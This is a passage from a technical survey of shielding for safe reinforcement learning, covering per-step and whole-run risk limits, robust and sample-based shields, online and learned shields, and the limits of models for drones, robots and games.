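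In their 2025 overview, they tried thresholds ε of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 with h = 20 on the delivery drone that wind can push off course. With ε = 0, the drone flew around the buildings and received a lower reward. The other two thresholds let it fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls. With these, it learned faster and received more reward than with ε = 0 or without a shield. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations.

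### Small risks add up

Suppose a risky action crashes a robot with probability 0.01 and otherwise returns it to the same state, where a risk-free exit is also available. The robot can take the risky action once and then leave by the exit, so the lowest achievable risk after choosing that action is 0.01. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 therefore allows the action every time the robot returns to the state. If the adviser keeps choosing it, the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, within 100 steps, and about 95 per cent within 300. The shield calculates risk as if the controller will behave as safely as possible from the next step on, but doesn't enforce this.

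A limit on the difference fails in the same way. A limit on the ratio blocks the risky action here, because the exit has a risk of 0 and every multiple of 0 is 0, but it fails in plants where some risk is unavoidable. In an example from Heck and colleagues, the last step of every run fails with probability 0.1. Before that step, the adviser twice chooses between a risk-free action and one that fails with probability 0.1. A shield that allows up to twice the least risk permits the risky action each time, because taking it and then acting as safely as possible has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is below the limit of 0.2. If the adviser takes it both times, the total risk is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which exceeds the limit.

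Könighofer and colleagues describe the same weakness in their own shields. In their example, each of four steps offers a safe action and one with a 10 per cent risk, and the limit for the whole run is also 10 per cent. A policy may take the risky action only once, but the shield allows it at every step, for a total risk of 34 per cent. They accept this because the alternative blocks actions because of risks the plant has already survived, and tends to be conservative and hard to compute.

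A per-step threshold doesn't limit the risk of the whole flight, which someone needs to know when deciding whether to launch a drone. That risk adds up over the flight, even though a drone that has survived nine risky moves is in no more danger than a new drone in the same place.

### Why a safe shield must block some safe policies

Heck and colleagues study two guarantees for the whole run. A shield is strongly safe if the total risk is at most ν whatever the adviser proposes. It is strongly permissive if it never changes the actions of a policy whose total risk is at most ν. The ordinary safety shield has both properties when ν = 0, but Heck and colleagues prove that for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state plant for which no shield has both.

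In the plant for ν = 0.5, a robot enters a left or a right room with equal probability, and each room offers a safe action and a fatal one. An adviser that chooses the fatal action in only one room, whether the left or the right, has a total risk of 0.5, which is within the limit, but one that chooses it in both rooms has a risk of 1.

Suppose the robot is in the left room and the adviser proposes the fatal action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the adviser that is fatal only on the left. If the shield allows the action, it must block the fatal action on the right to keep the third adviser within the limit, and so it interferes with the adviser that is fatal only on the right.

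A run passes through only one room, so the shield cannot observe what the adviser would have done in the other. With a readable model of the adviser, the controller could compute the risk of the adviser's whole policy before the run starts. But the safety guarantee would then depend on that model being accurate, and the agreement game avoids this dependence.

### Keeping a tally of risk

Without such a model, a shield has to assume something about the paths the run did not take. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the adviser would have chosen the safest actions there. For each step of the actual run, it adds

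(probability of the run so far) × (ρ(s, a) − ρ(s))

to a tally. It allows a proposal if the tally stays at or below ν − ρ(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state, and otherwise allows only the safest actions.

This solves the repeated-risk example. With ν = 0.1, the first use of the risky action adds 0.01, the second adds 0.99 × 0.01, and so on. After ten uses the total is 0.096. An eleventh would raise it to 0.105, so the shield then allows only the exit. But in the two-room example, each fatal action adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is just within the limit. The shield allows it in whichever room the robot enters, and the total risk can reach 1. The optimistic shield is strongly permissive but not strongly safe.

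The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous actions on all other paths. It allows a risky action only after the adviser has avoided enough risk on the actual path to keep the total risk below ν even under this assumption. This makes it strongly safe, but it blocks the fatal action in both rooms and every use of the risky action in the repeated-risk example. In the experiments, it allowed the same actions as a shield for sure safety.

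### Building a shield from past behaviour

A strongly safe shield can allow more by dividing the permitted risk in advance. In the two rooms, it could allow the fatal action with probability up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right, because the total risk is then at most 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow any further policy without exceeding the limit. They prove that every MDP has a saturated shield, but the proof gives no algorithm for computing one.

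The practical method starts with the shield for sure safety and a log of the adviser's past proposals. It tries to add permission for each proposal, together with the history that led to it. After each addition, it computes the highest total risk of any permitted policy and withdraws the new permission if that risk is above ν. The order of the log matters because a useless permission added early can use up allowed risk that a later one needs.

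An online version collects the proposals while the plant runs and updates the shield between runs. It blocks a new risky proposal the first time and may allow it from the next run on. Updating during a run would break the guarantee. In the two-room example, the shield would allow the fatal action in whichever room the robot had just entered, so the total risk would be 1 even though each updated shield is safe on its own.

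The researchers tested the shields on three grids and on a power management task, in which a device should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The table shows results for an adviser trained only for reward, with a limit of ν = 0.2. The per-step shield limits the difference in risk. "Allowed" is the share of the adviser's choices that the shield left unchanged.

| Task | Risk without a shield | Sure safety: allowed | Per-step shield: risk, allowed | Built from a log: risk, allowed |
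|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 12.5% | 2.0% | 12.5%, 73.5% | 12.5%, 96.8% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% | 47.9%, about 100% | 9.7%, 90.8% |
| Small drone grid | 24.0% | 20.7% | 24.0%, about 100% | 20.0%, 65.6% |
| Large drone grid | 91.2% | 16.0% | 13.9%, 91.5% | 20.0%, 74.3% |

The per-step shield exceeded the limit in two of the four tasks, where it hardly intervened. On the large drone grid it had less risk and allowed more actions than the shield built from a log, but a designer could not have relied on this beforehand. The online version allowed between 53.8 and 93.6 per cent of choices in the four tasks, slightly less than the shield built from a log.

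The log-based method works less well when histories seldom repeat. With an adviser that chose at random on the small drone grid, it allowed 72.2 per cent of choices, no more than the shield for sure safety. A version that decides from the current state alone allowed 81.2 per cent in the same test, with a risk of 2.7 per cent. In many other cases, ignoring history made the shield much stricter.

These shields need moderate computing time and memory. In the speed tests, the online shield handled at least 700 proposals per second, compared with at least 2,200 for the shield for sure safety, and no shield needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. In most tasks, 40,000 construction steps brought the share of allowed choices close to its highest value. All the guarantees assume that the designer knows every transition probability exactly.

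### Letting the adviser divide the risk

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It uses a robust MDP, which gives a set of possible probability distributions for each state and action. For example, the designer may know only that the risky action crashes the robot with a probability between 0.005 and 0.02. The shield has to keep the total risk below the limit for every choice of distributions from these sets, including choices that change from step to step.

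The shield works with a budget y, which starts at the permitted total risk. Along with each action, the adviser submits a budget y(s′) for every possible next state. That budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from s′ in the worst case, and it is always 1 for a bad state. The shield accepts the proposal if

max over the possible distributions μ of Σ μ(s′) y(s′) ≤ y.

If the adviser proposes a random mix of actions, the shield averages the left-hand side over those actions, so the expected budget never rises. Since the budget is 1 in every bad state, the probability of reaching a bad state is at most the initial budget.

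In the repeated-risk example with a known crash probability of 0.01 and a budget of 0.1, the crash uses 0.01 × 1 of the budget and leaves 0.09 for the other outcome. That outcome has probability 0.99, so the budget after surviving is 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091. The adviser can take the action ten times before the budget is too small. If the crash probability could be as high as 0.02, the adviser can take the action only five times. When the true probability is 0.01, those five actions carry a total crash risk of 4.9 per cent, although the limit is 10 per cent.

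An adviser whose advice is fatal only in the left room can assign a budget of 1 to that room and 0 to the right room. One whose advice is fatal only in the right room can do the opposite. Both fit the initial budget of 0.5, but no division of it allows both rooms to have an action that is certain to be fatal. The impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues doesn't apply here, because the adviser has to commit to its choices for both rooms before the robot enters either.

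Hamel-De le Court and colleagues claim that their shield admits exactly the safe policies of the robust MDP. Every admitted policy is safe, even if the shield uses only upper bounds on the lowest achievable risks. Admitting every safe policy requires more conditions. The shield can match the expected reward of any safe policy if it uses the exact values of these risks, but it may lose some reward if it uses approximate values. If the shield uses a simplified plant model, each simplified history must also correspond to only one real history. Pac-Man meets this condition when the model leaves out the coins, because his path determines which coins are left.

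"Safe" also means safe for every distribution in the sets, so the shield can block a policy that would be safe in the real plant. The implementation is stricter still because it uses a fixed rule to divide the budget, adding the same margin to the lowest achievable risk of every next state. In the two-room example, each room gets a budget of 0.5, so an adviser can choose the fatal action with probability 0.5 in each room but can no longer choose it with certainty in one of them. The safety guarantee still holds for the implementation, but the result on matching every safe policy doesn't.

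### From samples to a high-confidence guarantee

The researchers obtain the sets by trying every action in every state many times in a simulator and counting the outcomes. A standard statistical method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, turns each count into a range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. For example, if the robot never crashes in 300 trials of an action, a 95 per cent interval for the crash probability runs from 0 to 1.2 per cent.

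A shield that used the observed frequency would treat an action with no crashes in 300 trials as risk-free and allow it without limit. Yet if the true crash probability were 0.5 per cent, 300 trials would still pass without a crash 22 per cent of the time.

All the intervals have to be correct at once. If each may be wrong with probability τ and the model has k transitions, the probability that any of them is wrong is at most kτ. A model with 100 transitions therefore needs τ = 0.0005 for an overall confidence of 95 per cent. No number of trials can prove that an outcome is impossible, so the designer must either know which outcomes can occur or assume a minimum probability for each possible outcome.

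Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair, with an overall confidence of 95 per cent. In Pac-Man, the permitted probability of touching the ghost was 5 per cent, or 50 per cent on slippery ground. The shield's model of the game left out the coins and had only 4,624 states.

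The robust shields stayed within the limits in the tests. Shields built from observed frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limits when the number of samples was small or moderate. With few samples, the robust shields were overly cautious, and in slippery Pac-Man the ranges were at first too wide for any shield to exist. As the number of samples grew, rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities.

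These tests are weak evidence of safety on their own. The researchers evaluated 15 episodes for each of three training runs. A policy with a 10 per cent chance of a violation in any given episode would still complete 15 episodes without one about one time in five. The case for safety depends on the proof and on how well the simulator matches the plant.

### Counting model errors as risk

An earlier design, the Safe-visor architecture, also enforces a total risk limit but applies to noisy systems with continuous states. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) lets the designer choose the highest acceptable probability η of violating the specification within a fixed number of steps. A supervisor works like a post-shield that takes the history into account. Its replacement actions come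 from a trusted fallback controller designed to maximize the probability of meeting the specification. The paper calls this fallback the "safety advisor", although the adviser has the opposite role elsewhere in this subject.

In the paper's running example, one car follows another whose speed varies at random. The distance between them must never leave the range from 0 to 10. Within eight steps it must also fall to 3 or less, and then stay there for three steps. A finite model of the distance and both speeds would have a million states and need about 149,000 gigabytes of memory for its transition probabilities. Zhong and colleagues first reduce the system to one dimension, so their model has 101 states and needs only 1.55 megabytes.

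The smaller model follows the real distance only approximately. If the two distances are within 0.8 of each other at one step, they remain so at the next with probability at least 0.99. Over ten steps, the probability that they drift further apart could therefore be up to 9.6 per cent. The guarantee has to allow for both the gap of up to 0.8 and the chance of exceeding it, so the unverified controller is allowed less risk. An earlier version of the architecture ignored the error from dividing the state space into cells, so the researchers could check its guarantee only by experiment.

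### What the three guarantees promise

| Guarantee | Promise to the user | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Sure safety | No run violates the requirement | The model includes every possible outcome |
| Probability-bounded safety | The risk of a violation per run is at most ν | The model's probabilities are correct, or the proof accounts for their errors |
| High-confidence safety | With a stated confidence, such as 95 per cent, the risk per run is at most ν | The samples represent the real plant, and the designer knows the possible outcomes or their minimum probability |

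A limit per run still allows many violations over the life of a plant. With ν = 0.05, the probability of at least one violation in 20 independent missions can be as high as 64 per cent. Violations can also accumulate during training, where a learner may need thousands of episodes.

The 5 per cent of doubt in a high-confidence guarantee is the risk that the samples are misleading, in which case the same wrong ranges apply to every mission and all of them may exceed the limit. Before anyone collects the samples, the probability of a violation in the first mission can therefore be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75 per cent.

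A change in the plant also affects the guarantees differently. If the wind starts pushing a drone off course 20 per cent of the time instead of 5, a shield for sure safety still works, because its model already includes that outcome. A shield that relies on the 5 per cent figure loses its guarantee, and a robust shield keeps its guarantee only if the range of probabilities it assumes for the wind includes 20 per cent.

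## Where the model comes from: large, continuous, changing and unknown systems

Every guarantee described so far holds for a model of the plant, and someone has to supply that model. A few lines of arithmetic were enough to model the water tank. But other plants have too many states to list, quantities that vary continuously, requirements that change during operation, or behaviour that nobody has described in advance.

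### From a written model to a running shield

If the designer can write the model down, software can build the shield from it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents TempestPy, a Python library that does this for standard reinforcement learning programs. The designer describes the safety-relevant part of the plant in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models, and specifies which states are unsafe and how many steps ahead to look. TempestPy computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training starts, and the shield then applies a per-step risk threshold, such as 0.05.

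The designer also writes a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. An error in this function is as dangerous as an error in the model, because the shield then looks up the wrong state. When no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the least risky actions. So even with a threshold of 0, the fact that a shield runs without reporting an error does not prove that the plant started in the winning region.

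The evaluation used two small grid worlds, with five training runs per setting. The library generates the models for such grids automatically, so they match the environments exactly. On a slippery grid with lava, shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 led to high rewards early in training and few violations. On the other grid, an opponent patrolled a fixed route, and a shield with a threshold of 0 allowed for anything the opponent might do. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the opponent kept catching the unshielded one. The paper reports no computing times. TempestPy is restricted to small models because it has to store every state individually.

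### Large systems: computing only the near future

A shield can avoid analysing the whole model if it computes the safety of actions only when the plant is about to need them. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, illustrate this with a service robot in a factory, where it shares narrow corridors with transporters. The robot only has to make a decision at crossings, so the shield can use the time the robot spends in a corridor to prepare for the next crossing:

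1. When the robot enters a corridor, the shield records the positions of all vehicles.
2. It builds a small MDP of everything that can happen until the robot reaches the crossing and in the h steps after that. The transporters choose their routes with known probabilities.
3. For each way the robot could go at the crossing, it computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision within this period.
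4. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the directions that are too risky.

The calculation averages over the positions the transporters may have reached by then. If a direction is fatal for one of ten equally likely positions and safe for the others, its risk is 0.1, so a shield with a limit of 0.2 allows it even when the transporters are in the fatal position. The shield therefore repeats the calculation whenever a transporter chooses a route, if there is enough time left.

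Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested the method on a two-player version of the video game Snake. A player wins by eating all apples of its own colour first or by making the other snake crash. The number of possible positions grows exponentially with the length of the snakes, but the computing time hardly changed when the snakes grew from 10 to 15 cells. The computing time did grow exponentially with h. For h up to 17, all computations took less than a second. For h = 20, they took less than a second on average and about 3 seconds in the worst case. For h close to 30, they took over 10 seconds on average and minutes in the worst case. An earlier shield for a similar game took about six hours to compute in advance with h = 10.

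In the first learning experiment, with h = 15, the shielded agent won 96 of 100 games and the unshielded agent won 54. The comparison favours the shield because the agent's only input was the distance to the next apple, so without a shield it could not detect the other snake.

Later experiments used deep neural networks that took the whole map as input. In one experiment, the rewards encouraged the agent to cut off the other snake, which meant taking risks. Some shields gave the agent a penalty of 100 for every blocked action, so it could learn which actions were unsafe. The table shows wins in 1,000 games after training. The risk limit is the highest collision risk the shield accepted during training. The shield used in the test had a limit of 0.01.

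| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, risk limit 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties, risk limit 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties, risk limit 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

With the shield, all four agents did about equally well and never lost through a collision. Without it, the agents that had trained behind a shield did worse than the one that had not. The penalties reduced this gap but did not close it. The researchers suspect that an agent finds it hard to learn from a penalty for an action that might cause a crash only many steps later. A designer who trains an agent behind a shield therefore has more reason to keep the shield afterwards.

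### What a limited horizon misses

An online shield can let the plant enter a trap if the resulting safety violation is more than h steps away. Suppose a transporter follows the service robot into a 20-step dead end. With h = 15, the shield detects no danger at the entrance, and once the robot is inside, every action leads to a collision. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring crossings, but this doesn't rule out longer traps.

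In some plants, a limited horizon is enough for a hard guarantee. For the car near the edge, the safety-game algorithm deleted states in only two rounds, so looking two steps beyond the proposed action identifies every unsafe action. But in a large plant, the designer usually cannot know the number of rounds without solving the whole game.

The method's computing time also has no upper limit. If the shield hasn't finished computing when the robot reaches the crossing, the robot has to wait. A factory robot can usually wait safely, but a car at full speed cannot.

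### Continuous systems: dividing the state space into cells

A ball's height and velocity can take infinitely many values, so no program can list its states. Brorholt and colleagues turn such a plant into a finite game. In their main example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing. Every 0.1 seconds the player either hits the ball or does nothing, and a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres high. The ball loses 3 to 15 per cent of its speed at each bounce.

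The method divides the plane of heights and velocities into square cells. For each cell and action, it lists every cell that the ball can reach within 0.1 seconds from some point in the starting cell. A cell is initially safe if all its points are safe. The usual deletion then removes cells in which every action can lead out of the remaining set. While the plant runs, the shield finds the cell that contains the current state and allows the actions that are safe there.

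This is sound if the lists are complete, because wherever the ball is within its cell, its next position then lies in one of the listed cells. A strategy that wins the finite game therefore also keeps the real ball bouncing. The shield is somewhat too strict, because it treats an action as unsafe for the whole cell even if the action is unsafe at only one point.

The method loses its guarantee when it computes the lists of reachable cells. For plants whose equations contain functions such as sine, no algorithm can always decide whether one cell is reachable from another. Brorholt and colleagues therefore simulate the plant from a small grid of points in each cell and record where it ends up. For random influences, they can use the worst case, such as the greatest loss of speed in a bounce. Simulation never adds a cell that the ball cannot reach, but it can miss a reachable cell, possibly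 the one where the ball stops bouncing.

The researchers compared this with JuliaReach, a program that computes lists with no omissions but possibly some superfluous cells:

| Method | Cell width | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 2 × 2 points per cell | 0.02 | 2 minutes | unsafe run found |
| Sampling, 4 × 4 points per cell | 0.02 | 2 minutes | no unsafe run found |
| Sampling, 4 × 4 points per cell | 0.01 | 19 minutes | no unsafe run found |
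| JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 0.01 | 24.5 hours | initial state counts as unsafe |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 0.01 | 41 hours | safe by construction |

At the same cell width, the sound method took about 130 times as long as sampling, and with the larger time step it was too conservative to produce a usable shield. The two shields that worked at this width were nearly the same.

The tests consisted of a million runs with an adviser that chose actions at random. If none of a million runs is unsafe, the risk per run is below about five in a million with 99 per cent confidence. But this bound holds only for the adviser tested. Another adviser could steer the plant to places where sampling missed a cell. A sound shield keeps the plant safe with any adviser.

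A shield can also pass a test when its model is faulty. For the voltage converter with wide cells, a grid of two sampling points per dimension produced a shield that passed. With three or four points, the initial state was outside the computed winning region. The first shield existed only because the sampling had missed some transitions.

### Changing requirements: combining shields at runtime

A robot in an unknown building discovers obstacles as it moves, so its safety requirement changes while it runs. Corsi and colleagues avoid solving a game from scratch each time the requirement changes. They divide the robot's surroundings into cells and list every reachable cell, so the method is sound for the model.

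With 20 by 20 cells around the robot, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements of obstacles, far too many to prepare for individually. The method therefore computes 400 shields before the robot starts, each for a single blocked cell. When the robot sees several obstacles, the method takes the shields for the blocked cells and keeps only the actions that all of them allow. This removes no useful action, because a controller that avoids all the obstacles also avoids each one.

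The remaining actions may still lead to a state with no safe action. Suppose a corridor ends in a fork with both branches blocked, and the robot cannot turn back. Each shield accounts for only one obstacle, so it allows the robot to enter and take the other branch. At the fork, the shields therefore have no action in common. The method deletes the fork, then every action that could lead there, and repeats this until nothing changes. The result is the most permissive shield for all the obstacles together. This deletion is faster than solving the game from scratch because the individual shields have already excluded many actions.

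The robot must also be prepared for obstacles it cannot see yet, so the shield treats the area just outside its field of view as blocked. Corsi and colleagues argue that each shield leaves the robot in a state that the next shield can handle, because some of the space that counted as blocked turns out to be free. They do not mention the space that drops out of view behind the robot, which the next shield treats as blocked again. This omission matters little for a robot that can stop almost anywhere, but it could matter for a vehicle that needs room to turn.

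The researchers tested the method on 70 random navigation problems for each of three cell sizes. Preparation took about 3 minutes with the largest cells and 19 minutes with the smallest. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average. Updating was almost always faster than solving the game again, up to five times faster with the smallest cells. It is still slow for this robot, whose model has a time step of 0.1 seconds, so a one-second update arrives ten steps late. The shielded robot sometimes got stuck, and the method only covers obstacles that don't move.

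### Unknown systems: learning the model during training

If nobody can write a model, a program can try to learn one from the adviser's experience. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that builds a finite automaton while the adviser trains. The program arranges all recorded sequences of actions and observations in a tree, where each node represents one history. It then merges nodes that seem to represent the same situation and solves a safety game on the resulting automaton. As more data arrive, it rebuilds the automaton and the shield.

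Merging allows the shield to block actions that the adviser has never tried. If a robot has hit a wall after one history, and the program merges that history with another, the shield blocks the same move after both. The standard algorithm merges two nodes unless the data rule out the merge. Early in training there is too little data to rule out many merges, and the resulting shields blocked many harmless actions. The new version merges two nodes only if the same sufficiently long sequence has followed both.

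Actions with unknown effects count as safe, because the adviser could not learn anything otherwise. The shield therefore usually blocks a kind of accident only after it has happened. Waga and colleagues' safety proof applies only once the learned automaton covers everything the plant can do. The automaton eventually does so for the actions the shield allows, if the adviser keeps trying all of them and each episode is long enough. The proof also assumes that the shield can observe everything random that happens, and the researchers removed unobservable randomness from their test tasks.

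They tested the method on seven tasks, with 30 training runs each. In a car-racing game, the number of training episodes in which the car spun off the road fell by about 77 per cent compared with unshielded training. In a grid world with a second robot that moved at random, the number of episodes with a collision fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. Controllers trained with the shield in that grid world were safe in 73 per cent of test episodes, compared with 80 per cent for those trained without it, perhaps because the shield had also blocked useful experience. In a taxi task, the share of safe episodes rose from 57 to 100 per cent. Learning the automaton added as much as two and a half hours to training.

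Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, treat unfamiliar actions as risky instead. They look for a set of states Ω from which some policy keeps the plant inside Ω for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε (for example, 20 steps with a probability of at least 95 per cent).

If the transition probabilities were known, the highest probability of staying in Ω could be computed backwards. It is p_N(x) = 1 for every state x in Ω at the end, and for the earlier steps

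pⱼ(x) = max over actions u of E[ pⱼ₊₁(x′) | x, u ],

where x′ is the next state and all states outside Ω have the value 0. To estimate these averages from data, the method assumes that each transition probability is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. Only the weights are unknown, and a form of linear regression can estimate what the calculation needs. The method then uses a cautious lower bound in place of each estimate. The bound is low for actions unlike those in the data, so the method tends to exclude states that depend on such actions. It removes every state whose bound is below 1 − ε and repeats the calculation on the smaller set until nothing changes.

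This cautious approach also requires the designer to know the right features and supply an initial set of safe states, since a shield without data would have no basis for allowing anything. The proof requires separate data for each of the N backward steps, and it covers a set chosen independently of those data. In practice, the program repeatedly uses the same data to search for the set and update the shield. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not automatically extend to this procedure, which they call a "practical data-driven shielding template".

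### Learning about the plant without breaking the requirement

A controller learns what an action does by trying it, but a hard requirement limits which actions the controller may try. If the designer has a list of candidate models and knows that one of them is correct, the controller has to be safe in every candidate it has not yet ruled out.

The safety game must also keep track of which candidates remain, because a move that is safe in each candidate can be unsafe when the robot doesn't know which one is correct. Suppose a corridor leads to a fork where only the left branch is open in one candidate and only the right branch in the other, and the robot cannot turn back. Entering the corridor is safe in each candidate, but a robot that doesn't know which is correct has no safe move at the fork.

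This can permanently prevent the controller from performing well. Suppose a bridge is worth a reward of 10 and a detour is worth 8. In candidate A the bridge always holds, and in candidate B it collapses in one crossing out of 100. The controller must not cross while B remains possible. Watching other vehicles cross doesn't help, because any number of successful crossings is also possible in B. The controller therefore takes the detour forever, even if A is correct. Under a high-confidence guarantee, the controller could discard B with a small risk of error after watching 500 successful crossings in a row, because the probability of this happening in B is only 0.7 per cent.

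Under a hard requirement, the controller needs a test that is safe in both A and B and can produce a result that is impossible in B. For example, if a sensor beside the bridge reports a steel beam only in A, one such report rules out B. The controller can use the bridge from then on, provided it can get there from the sensor.

Candidates that differ only in their probabilities are much easier to handle. Sure safety depends only on which outcomes are possible, so all these candidates have the same winning region. The controller may therefore use every action that is safe in the real plant and estimate the probabilities as it runs, although it may perform worse while it is learning.

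### When the decisive fact is missing from the model

All of these methods can fail if no candidate model includes the fact that matters for safety. A warehouse robot with a perfect model of its own movements and of every mapped wall can still drive into a glass door that its sensors cannot detect, because the safety proof, though correct, does not cover the door.

One option is a conservative abstraction, which allows for disturbances whose causes nobody has listed. In the model by Corsi and colleagues, the robot's position can deviate by up to 0.01 units in each direction at every step. The guarantee holds whether the deviation comes from worn tyres, a draught or an uneven floor, as long as it stays within this limit. A larger margin covers larger deviations but leaves fewer safe actions, and if the margin is too large, no controller exists. A margin for small deviations also doesn't cover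 an obstacle missing from the model, such as a glass door.

The controller can also check at runtime whether the model still fits. If it doesn't, the controller can stop the plant or update the model, as the adaptive shields for traffic lights do. Both remedies prevent damage only if the controller detects the mismatch early enough. In the water tank example, it can do so if the level is still low enough when the inflow first exceeds the modelled limit. In the glass door example, it may not detect the mismatch until the collision.

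Confidence bounds cover the error from having too little data, but not the error from collecting it under the wrong conditions. If all the trials of a braking manoeuvre took place on a dry road, more trials make the estimate for dry roads more precise, and the shield becomes more likely to allow late braking. If the model has no variable for rain, it applies the same narrow interval on a wet road. The method by Hashimoto and colleagues has the same limitation, because its bounds assume that the list of features is complete. A designer can reduce this risk by collecting data under many conditions and by stopping the plant when conditions differ from those in the data, but someone must first think to measure the relevant conditions, such as whether the road is wet.
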